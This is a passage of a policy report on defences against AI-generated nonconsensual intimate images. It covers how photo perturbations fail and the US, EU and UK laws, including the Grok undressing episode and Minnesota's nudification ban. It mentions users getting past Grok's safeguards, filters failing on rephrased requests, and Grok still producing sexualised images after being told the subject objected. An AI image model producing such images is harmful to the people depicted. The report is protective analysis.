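This assumes that Bob has only protected photos. Protected photos still degrade fine-tuning somewhat when they are mixed with clean ones, but a zero-shot attacker can use one clean photo and ignore the rest. If Bob doesn't know which one is clean, he can try them all.

Near-complete coverage is therefore not enough. Suppose 50 photos of Alice are online and each has a 95% chance of being protected. The chance that all 50 are protected is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The unprotected photos are likely to be ones she doesn't control, such as those in a school newsletter, on an employer's website or in a friend's holiday album. They don't have to be good portraits either. ArcFace takes a 112 by 112 pixel image of a face as input, so a face of that size in the back row of a group photo has as much detail as the encoder can use. An in-context editor would probably work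 better with a larger face.

When an editor accepts several reference pictures, it is also unclear whether protected photos of Alice still interfere if Bob adds a clean one. Grebe and colleagues gave FLUX.2 four references at once (two portraits, an object or animal, and a setting) and protected them one at a time. Protecting either portrait changed how that person came out, even though the other three references were clean. But the clean pictures showed other people and things, so these examples don't show whether a clean photo of the same person would undo the protection. A test with one clean and three protected photos of the same person would be easy to run.

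Protecting new photos may do little against a determined stranger if a person already has years of photos online. It could do more for someone with few public pictures, such as a child whose parents have just begun to post.

### Harm without a likeness

A picture can also hurt Alice when the face in it isn't hers. For example, DeContext and FaceLock can leave a sexual scene intact around a stranger's face. Such a picture counts as a successful defence under both the identity score and the edit success rate.

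The edit success rate also overstates how well a defence protects people because it counts edits with serious visual defects as failures. Grebe and colleagues justify this rule by pointing out that a visibly broken picture is no longer convincing as evidence. That is sensible for a fabricated bribe or car crash, where the harm depends on people being fooled. But sexual images can humiliate someone even when everybody knows they are fake, so a defect such as a warped hand doesn't prevent the harm.

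In the five-rater study, 95.3% of ratings for VETO on FLUX.2 were for something worse than visual defects, such as a missing edit, a changed identity or another unrequested change. Visual defects are therefore not the main reason for VETO's low success rate. But the 95.3% includes any picture in which the harmful scene appeared with an altered face. VetoBench also has no sexual category, so its results for defamation and graphic violence are only a rough guide to nonconsensual intimate images.

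One of the DLADiff tests shows that a measure of protection can be far from what the protected person wants. Jia and colleagues ran a detector for "not safe for work" content on pictures from models fine-tuned on protected photos, and they treat a higher rate of flagged pictures as better protection. The detector flagged 73% of the pictures with DLADiff and 26% with Mist. Software found a face in only 7% of DLADiff's pictures, so the detector may have been reacting to badly distorted images. Without a figure for unprotected photos, nobody can tell whether protection raised the rate. Someone who protects her photos because she fears sexual images wouldn't count more flagged pictures as a success.

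A better test would check whether each picture contains the harmful content and whether someone who knows the victim would think it shows her. Defences that block the edit altogether should do well on both checks.

### What it costs the owner

The first drawback of protection for owners is that it changes how their photos look. Chen and colleagues describe semi-transparent marks on photos protected with Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and DisDiff, and an attacker who sees these marks also knows there is something to remove. Mi and colleagues write that owners of face photos generally won't accept the perturbation budgets of 11/255 and 17/255 common in earlier work. NullEdit's default of 16/255 and Copying as Defense's 12/255 are in the same range. Xiong and colleagues tried several budgets for IDGuardian and settled on 8/255, because 4/255 protected too little and 16/255 spoiled the photo.

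VCPro tries to reduce the visible damage. The owner marks the part of the photo that matters, such as the face, and the program minimises

$$c \cdot D(x, x+\delta) - L'(x+\delta) + \alpha$$

$L'$ is the generator's noise-prediction error inside the marked area minus the error outside it. $D$ measures how much the perturbation changes the photo's coarse content, where Mi and colleagues think people notice changes most, and $c$ sets how much visibility counts. The constant $\alpha$ is the amount of disruption considered sufficient, but adding a constant doesn't change which perturbation is best, so the formula only weighs visibility against disruption in a fixed ratio.

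At a budget of 8/255, viewers voting on visual quality preferred VCPro's photos to those of five rival defences 68% to 96% of the time. They preferred the untouched originals to VCPro's photos in 64% of votes on one face collection and 77% on the other. VCPro also disrupted DreamBooth less than Anti-DreamBooth did. On a five-point quality scale, pictures generated from VGGFace2 photos scored 3.95 without protection, 2.06 with VCPro and 1.03 with Anti-DreamBooth. Because VCPro penalises coarse changes, it favours the fine patterns that compression tends to remove.

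The viewers chose the better-looking picture, which is a harder test for a protected photo than whether they would post it. Many people already post filtered photos and may not mind a slight texture if they think it protects them.

Some defences also need a lot of computing power. For a photo of 1024 by 1024 pixels, VETO took six minutes on a data-centre chip. DeContext ran out of memory on a chip with 80 gigabytes, and took about two hours once part of the work moved to the computer's ordinary memory. Many phone photos are larger. Of the defences covered here, a trained network like IDProtector, which needs less than a second on a graphics card, is the most plausible to run on a phone.

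A social network is better placed to protect people than any single user. It could perturb every upload, including the group photos that Alice's friends post, and do so after its own resizing and compression, so those steps couldn't weaken the protection. When new editors appear, it could also replace the perturbations on photos it still hosts, though not on copies people have already saved. But the company would make its users' pictures slightly worse to prevent harm that mostly happens elsewhere, and millions of photos sharing a pattern would provide plenty of training data for removal tools.

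There is little evidence that people use these defences, and nobody yet knows how often they have stopped a real attacker. Xiong and colleagues have published IDGuardian's code, and Grebe and colleagues promise to publish VETO's, but most people who worry about strangers misusing their photos can't run research code on a large graphics card. Zhang and colleagues found no sustained use outside research of the encoder-based defences they surveyed.

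## Laws on making, sharing and removing nonconsensual images

A law against nonconsensual intimate images applies to the picture and what somebody does with it, whichever model made it, whereas a perturbation has to work on the model the attacker picks. A statute passed in 2025 covers a fake made with an editor released in November 2026 as well as one made with DreamBooth. It also covers a fake made from the school newsletter photo that Alice never had a chance to protect, and purifying the photo first gives Bob no defense in court. This is a good reason to rely on the law for anyone who doubts that perturbations last.

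Laws mostly apply after an image has been made, and many apply only once someone has shared it. Zero-shot personalization makes this gap more serious because Bob can make a sexual image of Alice on his own computer from one photo. If he keeps it there, no website has anything to take down, and a law that covers only sharing doesn't apply to him.

### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

The main US federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, its two main changes to federal law are new crimes of publishing intimate images and a requirement that online platforms remove such images when the person shown asks. The crimes took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement (IAPP, *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, 2026).

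The Act's term for a realistic fake is a "digital forgery". To convict someone over a forgery showing an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

1. The defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent.
2. The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
3. What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
4. The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

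For a genuine image, prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person shown could reasonably expect privacy when the image was taken. Agreeing to be photographed doesn't count as agreeing to publication. If the person is under 18, the test is whether the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The Act leaves child sexual abuse material to older federal laws.

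The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. The court must also order restitution and make the offender forfeit any proceeds. Exceptions cover acts such as reporting an image to the police, using it in court or seeking help after receiving it.

The Act does not make it a crime to generate a nude picture of someone and keep it private. But if Bob threatens to publish such a picture of Alice in order to intimidate her, extort money from her or cause her distress, he breaks the law even if he never posts it. The maximum prison sentence for threatening to publish a forgery is 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a child.

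To count as a digital forgery, a picture must be one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't tell from a real one. Mi and colleagues, however, counted a protection as successful when viewers could tell that the generated picture was synthetic. If Alice's perturbation leaves blotchy skin on a sexual picture that everyone still recognises as her, Bob's lawyer could argue that the picture isn't a digital forgery. It isn't clear how a court would rule.

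DeContext and FaceLock raise a different problem because they put a stranger's face in the picture. The Act protects someone who appears in the image at least in part and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature is displayed in connection with it. A picture showing Alice's tattoo might qualify. A picture of a stranger's face and body captioned with Alice's name probably wouldn't, although it could still humiliate her.

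### The removal duty

The Act's removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host content from their users, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It doesn't apply to email or to broadband providers. A request for removal must be in writing and include:

- a physical or electronic signature, from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them;
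- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is there without consent;
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of. The duty covers intimate images and has no separate test of realism, so Alice may be able to get a flawed fake removed even if prosecutors couldn't charge Bob over it.

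The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part of the Act, including against non-profit organisations. Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, a week after the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Snapchat, to remind them of the deadline (FTC (2026)). The FTC also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them. Failing to comply can cost a platform $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

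Victims have to rely on the FTC, because the Act gives them no right to sue a platform that ignores them. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people to file a complaint if 48 hours had passed without a removal or a reply. The FTC doesn't appear to have sued any platform under the Act yet. It has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, telling them the removal duty applies to them too (FTC).

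The limit to identical copies matters a great deal because new pictures take so little time to make. At five seconds per edit, one copy of FLUX.1 Kontext running for 48 hours could produce about 34,500 pictures of Alice. If she reported one, none of the others would be identical to it, so the platform would have no duty to look for them until she reported them too. Few harassers would go that far, but Bob would need only a few seconds to replace each picture, and Alice would have to find and report every replacement.

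### Prosecutions so far

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and harassed his victims through calls, voicemails, texts and posts. He made more than 700 illicit images to post on a website for child sexual abuse material, and also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse (Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026)).

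In September, a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His devices had held over 3,000 abuse images, some of them real and others made with AI (404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act's maximum for an offence against an adult is two years, so his other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. The case shows that prosecutors can use the Act, but not how a judge would sentence someone who had only posted fakes.

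In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez only with publishing deepfakes, and each faces up to two years in prison. The Justice Department alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women. It also alleges that some of Hernandez's albums began with an ordinary picture of a woman that changed into a sexual one, and that some of the women were not public figures. Both men are presumed innocent.

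In June, federal agents used the Act to seize web domains for the first time. The domains had carried hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted American investigators to the site, and the Americans shared their evidence with France through an international cybercrime treaty. French police then arrested someone in Nice on French charges (Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*).

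All of these cases involve large-scale publication rather than a single fake shared within a school or office, the kind of case where a private person's one public photo is most likely to matter.

### The DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue

Since 2022, a federal law has let people sue someone who discloses their intimate images without consent. The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, would extend that right to intimate digital forgeries. It would let the person shown sue anyone who knowingly did one of the following without her consent:

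- made or possessed the forgery, intending to disclose it;
- disclosed it;
- asked for it and received it;
- made it, with no plan to disclose it, if the person was harmed or was reasonably likely to be harmed.

In each case, the defendant must also have known or recklessly disregarded that she did not consent. For the last item, he must also have known about or recklessly disregarded the harm or its likelihood.

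That last item would close much of the gap left by the Take It Down Act, at least in civil law. If Alice discovered that Bob had made a sexual image of her and kept it, she could sue him without showing that he meant to share it. But she would have few ways to learn of an image that never left Bob's computer.

The bill also defines an identifiable person more broadly. Someone can be identifiable from information displayed with the image as well as from her face or a birthmark, so a name in a caption could count. At least part of her body must still appear in the image, so it's unclear whether the bill would cover an image of a stranger labelled with her name. A label saying the image is fake would not protect the defendant. The realism test is the same as in the Take It Down Act, so visible damage from a perturbation could help a defendant here too.

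A successful plaintiff could choose a fixed sum of $150,000 instead of proving her losses, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could also recover legal costs, and the court could award punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the image. Judges could let her sue under a pseudonym, which matters because using her real name might bring the image more attention. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later.

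The DEFIANCE Act is not yet law. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, according to the official list of actions copied in The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The House received it the same day and held it at the desk, so no committee had taken it up. A matching House bill with 53 cosponsors went to the Judiciary Committee in May 2025 and had moved no further by the spring of 2026 (Legisletter's *H.R. 3562* (2026)).

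On 17 November, Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to press for a vote on the DEFIANCE Act, which CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described as stalled. She told reporters that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), from the campaigning site YAC News, reported on 26 November that House leaders had scheduled no vote. By early December the bill was still at the desk, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of what members of Congress have said about bills. Semblen found eight members on record in support, none against and 525 with no recorded position, so the delay doesn't seem to come from open opposition.

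The bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next one, but it would have to go through both chambers from the start.

### State laws

Almost every US state has some criminal law on deepfakes, according to IAPP, and the Take It Down Act doesn't displace these laws. They vary widely, including on whether making an image is itself a crime. Texas criminalizes both producing and distributing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, while Minnesota's criminal law covers dissemination. YAC News describes a Minnesota case in which a law student found out that a family friend had made sexual images of her and roughly 80 other women. She knew of no law against this. The DEFIANCE Act would let states keep or pass laws at least as protective as its own provisions.

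### Britain, the European Union and Denmark

England and Wales go furthest in restricting the making of nonconsensual intimate images. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, has also been an offence there since 31 January 2024, when part of the Online Safety Act 2023 took effect. The basic offence doesn't require proof of intent to cause distress, but the maximum sentence rises to two years if the sharer had that intent or shared the image for sexual gratification.

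The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added two further offences, which took effect on 6 February 2026. One is intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult who doesn't consent, unless the creator reasonably believes the adult does. The other is asking someone to create such an image, even if nobody makes it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant planned to share the picture or wanted to hurt anyone, so Bob commits an offence as soon as his editor produces the nude picture of Alice. Only magistrates' courts hear these cases, so the penalties are lower than for the worst kinds of sharing, but they can include prison.

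The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter sexually explicit material of someone without consent and then make it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause that person serious harm. This does not cover creating such material without sharing it, and may not cover sending a picture to one friend. Threatening to publish such material in order to coerce someone must also be a crime. Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison and give their authorities ways to have the material removed quickly.

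A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law before prosecutors can use it. The deadline is 14 June 2027, so in December 2026 some countries may still have no matching law. The directive sets only a minimum, so any member state can make creating the images a crime.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. If somebody made an imitation public without consent, the person imitated could demand its removal and compensation. Parody and satire would stay legal. The right would cover nonsexual fakes, which the other laws here mostly leave out, such as one showing Alice in an invented office scandal. It would not cover a fake that Bob kept to himself.

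The Danish government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. Anyone who wants to use the right can first check the official Danish database of legislation to see whether the law is in force.

| Law | Making an image and keeping it | Sharing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | Not covered | A crime, as are threats to share | Crimes in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
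| US, DEFIANCE Act | Victim could sue if harm was done or likely | Victim could sue | Passed by the Senate, no House vote |
| England and Wales | A crime, as is asking for one | A crime | In force, sharing since January 2024 and making since February 2026 |
| EU directive | Not covered | A crime if public and likely to cause serious harm | Countries have until June 2027 to comply |
| Danish proposal | Not covered | Victim could demand removal and compensation | Start planned for March 2026, to be checked |

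A ban on creating these images is hard to enforce because anyone can run an editor at home, and police will rarely learn of an image that nobody else has seen. But private images do come to light when a partner picks up a phone, investigators search a computer for another reason, or the person who made the images tells someone. If creation is an offence, police can then charge the maker even if the images were never posted. The offence also makes clear to teenagers, who may think a fake is harmless if it stays on their phone, that making one is wrong. The number of people it deters is unknown.

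### Over-removal and false notices

The main objection to the Take It Down Act is to its removal duty. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), Jess Miers accepts that nonconsensual intimate images are a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". She argues that although its text targets these images, in practice it sets up a sweeping system for removing speech.

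Platforms have an incentive to remove lawful pictures too. Suppose a platform's reviewer thinks a reported nude picture is 95% likely to be lawful. If the FTC penalised every failure to remove an unlawful picture, leaving this one up would cost an average of 5% of $53,088, or about $2,650. Removing it would cost almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals when the unlawful publication seems apparent, and other US law already lets them remove most things they don't want. For a platform with 48 hours to decide and a queue of other notices, the cheapest policy is to remove everything reported.

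The FTC won't penalise every mistake. The Act requires platforms to "reasonably comply", so a platform that carefully reviewed a bad notice and refused it would have a defence, though smaller platforms may not want to risk relying on it.

Someone could also file a false notice against a rival's lawful adult content, or against a newsworthy photo that embarrasses a politician. The Take It Down Act's public-concern exception applies to the crime but not to the removal duty. Unlike US copyright law, which has a similar system, the Act doesn't let the person who posted the material send a counter-notice or make people liable for knowingly false claims. Notices must include a signature and contact details, which makes false ones somewhat traceable but doesn't restore the picture.

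Defenders of the duty can reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture does less harm than leaving up a nonconsensual sexual image. A platform can restore the picture a week later, but in that week the sexual image may reach everyone the victim knows, and nobody can undo that. Requiring more proof would also delay help for victims. This is a good argument for removing first and deciding later, but not against allowing appeals. Congress could add a counter-notice and a penalty for knowingly false requests without changing the 48-hour deadline.

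First Amendment concerns have come up again over another bill, which would create a way to report AI deepfakes for removal. Some senators raised them but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, and the bill cleared the Judiciary Committee (Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). The free-speech problem would be larger if the bill covers fakes that aren't sexual, because satire and political criticism often use a real person's face.

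### Offenders nobody can find

Criminal penalties and lawsuits both need a defendant. Michigan Public quotes experts who say these cases are getting harder to prosecute, and Congress acknowledges in the DEFIANCE Act's findings that victims may not be able to identify who made an image. An attacker who runs an open image editor on his own computer leaves no record with any company, and one who posts from a throwaway account in another country may be out of legal reach even if identified.

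The removal duty partly addresses this, since Alice can ask for a takedown without knowing who posted the picture. A domain can also be seized without knowing who is responsible. The June case shows that police from three countries, working together, can find the people behind a large site full of famous women. But a private person with one fake on an obscure forum is unlikely to get the same effort.

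Many offenders aren't anonymous to their victims, though. Miers traces the Take It Down Act to October 2023, when classmates of two high school students made fake explicit images of them from their public social media photos. The Minnesota student's images came from a family friend, and Strahler's victims included his former partners. The law can work well in such cases because the victim or her school can often identify the offender. Perturbations are weakest in these cases, because a classmate or ex-partner may already have unprotected photos of the victim.

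### How often removal works

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often platforms meet the 48-hour deadline, and the best evidence on removal predates the duty. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented women on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others.

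This was a small test on one platform, and X may handle reports differently now. It still suggests that platforms can remove pictures quickly and do so when the law gives them a reason. Copyright law gave X a reason in 2024, and the Take It Down Act is an attempt to give platforms one for intimate images. Its success will probably depend heavily on whether the FTC penalises platforms that don't comply.

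Without such a duty in place, a girl at a Texas school struggled for more than eight months to get Snapchat to take down images of her, according to YAC News. Snapchat is now one of the 15 companies that received the FTC's letter, and a repeat of her case would clearly violate that duty.

Removing an image from one site also does little to keep it off others. Guidance for platforms in the National Law Review recommends sharing hashes of removed images with StopNCII, a service for adults, or with a similar service for children run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from an image. Other platforms can compare the hashes of new uploads with the shared list and block matches without receiving the original picture. StopNCII also lets people create a hash on their own device, so if Alice has a copy of an image, she could list it before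 anyone posts it.

Hashes of this kind can match a picture that has been compressed or slightly cropped, which exact matching would miss. They can't match a new picture of the same person, so they work much better for genuine images, which may be few, than for generated ones. A platform could search for Alice's face instead, but it would have to run face recognition on every upload, and the search would also match her ordinary photos.

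## Laws on the tools and companies that generate them

Taking down one picture of Alice does not stop the service that made it. Some legislators have therefore turned to the companies that build, host and advertise the generators. They gained an example in the winter of 2025–26, when users of a large social network began publicly generating images that undressed people.

### What happened with Grok

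In late December 2025, the social network X added a one-click way to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Users could choose a photo a stranger had posted, ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or less clothing, and get the result in a public reply. This was zero-shot personalization that required one photo, one sentence and no technical effort.

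The most quoted estimate of the scale, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that users made about 3 million sexualised images with the tool in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Those images made up roughly 65% of the tool's output in that period and averaged about 190 a minute, according to testimony in the Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

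The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, so its figure for children is based on about 100 of them and could easily be off by a fifth. The "sexualised" category also includes people in swimwear and underwear, and the total doesn't show how many pictures were of real people who hadn't consented. If only one in ten were, that would still be 300,000 pictures in a week and a half.

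X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such requests in places where the pictures are illegal. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures after they told it the subject objected.

Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January. Five children then brought a class action in California, two Arkansas families sued over images of daughters under 15, and a British member of parliament sued over fakes of herself. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses on these and other claims, according to the Minnesota brief.

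xAI blames users who get around its safeguards, and has begun suing some of them (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). In its own court papers it counts 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 244 arrests, all in 2026. The company offers these figures as proof that it enforces its rules. Minnesota's lawyers use the same figures to show how much gets through.

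### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota legislators passed their law in spring 2026 by 197 votes to 1. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it.

Three women targeted by the same trusted friend testified for the bill. One told legislators that the friend had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another said that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a pornographic fake in the time it takes to walk between classes. A perturbation couldn't protect that classmate, because the 12-year-old would be using their own unperturbed photo.

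Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, nobody who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service may let a user "nudify" a picture with it, or do so on the user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote such a service either. A picture counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

- It shows an intimate part that the original photo of an identifiable person did not show.
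- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part is hers.

The legislators took their definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast (Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025)). The list suits a law about touching, but when applied to pictures it covers many that contain no nudity, because swimwear and short skirts show the inner thigh. This helps against the Grok pictures, many of which put people in bikinis, but it also covers harmless uses.

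The word "consent" doesn't appear in the act. If a clothes shop lets customers upload a photo of themselves in jeans and see a realistic image of themselves in a swimsuit, the shop seems to break the law, even though the customer asked for the picture and nobody else receives it.

The act exempts only tools that require the user's technical skill, which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the output. The law therefore doesn't cover someone who paints a nude body onto a photo by hand in ordinary editing software, though other laws may apply to what that person does with the picture.

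A person shown in a nudified picture can sue the provider for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. The act doesn't require proof that the provider knew or was careless. A service that blocked 99.9% of a million unlawful requests would let 1,000 through and could in theory face $500 million in penalties, though a court could set the amount far lower.

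### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and two days later asked the court to stop the state from enforcing it. US District Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on 31 July and a longer-lasting one on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed, which suggested that it didn't fear irreparable harm, and that the public interest weighed heavily on the state's side. He didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

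xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while the appeal continues. The order was a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays from CBS Minnesota. Courts normally weigh a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it may hint that the judges take xAI's argument seriously, but nobody can tell how seriously.

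#### The state's case

Minnesota's lawyers argue that the law regulates what a product can do, not speech. xAI calls its image generator a tool and describes the output as images that users create, so in the state's view the company's own speech is not at stake. The state also argues that xAI cannot claim to defend its users' speech, because it forbids them to make these pictures and has sued some of them.

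The lawyers compare the ban to the US copyright rule against supplying software that breaks digital locks. Courts have treated that rule as regulating conduct, and one court compared supplying such software to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores.

They also argue that other laws act too late, and cite testimony to the legislature that more than half of victims don't know who made the image. In the state's view, the injury to a person's dignity happens when the tool delivers the image to the user, even if the user never shares it.

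The state argues that the law is not too broad because the realism condition excludes parody, people can still make satirical pictures by other means, and xAI admits that it can switch off the nudifying function alone. The state adds that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. On the swimwear problem, it distinguishes a swimmer who chose to be photographed in trunks from a fully dressed person whom a machine puts in them.

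#### The critics' case

xAI argues that the law singles out pictures by what they show, so judges should apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, a state must prove that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The company accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent, and attacks the means. It objects that the law:

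- covers body parts that people routinely show in public, as Fortune (2026) reports from the complaint;
- makes no exception for news, art, science, medicine or politics;
- bans pictures that the person shown agreed to;
- punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce the ban, if a user gets past them.

Some critics have no sympathy for xAI. In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick says people who use these apps deserve to be shunned, but calls the law ridiculously overbroad. He contrasts it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow and included exemptions. He thinks a law limited to AI-generated images of child abuse might also have survived.

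The 2020 decision hurts the state's case more than its lawyers admit. They cite it to argue that nonconsensual sexual images have no constitutional protection. But in the passage that Masnick quotes, the court held that the state had failed to justify a new category of unprotected speech. The court upheld the law only because the law passed strict scrutiny, the test that Minnesota now says shouldn't apply.

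The state's "tool" argument also has a problem. Deciding whether a service breaks this law requires looking at what its pictures show, which makes it harder to describe the law as unrelated to content. The state's answer on consent seems weak too. A consenting adult has another way to get the picture, but the state doesn't explain why protecting unwilling people requires banning pictures made with consent.

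But xAI also has a hard task, because it is challenging the whole law at once and must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. It gives examples, such as politicians in a boxing ring, but no numbers, while the state can point to tens of thousands of reports of child abuse material. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California, because California's law on election deepfakes, which a court largely blocked, restricted political speech.

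The courts could well strike down the law as written but leave room for a narrower one. European Union legislators have already written something closer to that narrower version.

### The European Union's ban

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and adds two prohibited practices, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

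*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains when a provider is liable. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system's design makes that outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. A business that uses someone else's system is liable only if it uses the system to make such material. The ban doesn't cover edits that don't expose any more of the person.

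| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The person's consent | No exception for it | Explicit consent makes the picture lawful |
| The provider's safeguards | No exception for them | Adequate safeguards protect a provider that doesn't intend this use |
| Other exceptions | Tools that need the user's own skill | Edits that don't increase exposure |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for each access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
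| Status | On hold since 2 October 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

The swimwear shop would comply with the European rule if its customers explicitly agreed. A general image generator such as Grok would need working safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The hard cases will depend on what counts as "adequate". A filter that stops most requests but fails whenever the user rephrases them would probably not be adequate, because the failure is reproducible.

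The EU's AI Office has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over those built into the largest online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions, so the AI Office would oversee it instead of 27 national regulators.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects to how the ban came about. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), it argues that legislators rushed the ban and ignored the AI Act's own procedure for such changes. It also complains that companies in the EU can still export systems they may not sell at home. The European ban therefore does not help a victim in Minnesota if a European company sells the tool there.

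### Britain

The UK government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and in January 2026, during the Grok episode, it said it would do so through its Crime and Policing Bill. The ban was meant to punish companies that supply tools designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. Readers can check the official legislation website for the ban's final wording and start date.

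An offence limited to tools "designed to" undress people would cover an app that advertises only that function, but probably not a general image generator that undresses people when a user asks. The EU rule addresses this gap by making providers answerable for foreseeable results as well as intended ones. In England and Wales, someone who uses a general generator to undress a person still commits the creation offence.

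### Which services and models the rules reach

These rules work best against an identifiable company with an office and customers to lose. A hosted service can refuse requests and keep records, and it relies on other companies for services such as advertising. Minnesota's advertising ban could apply to a social network that runs adverts for a nudification site, although the act leaves in place the federal law that shields platforms from much liability for what others post.

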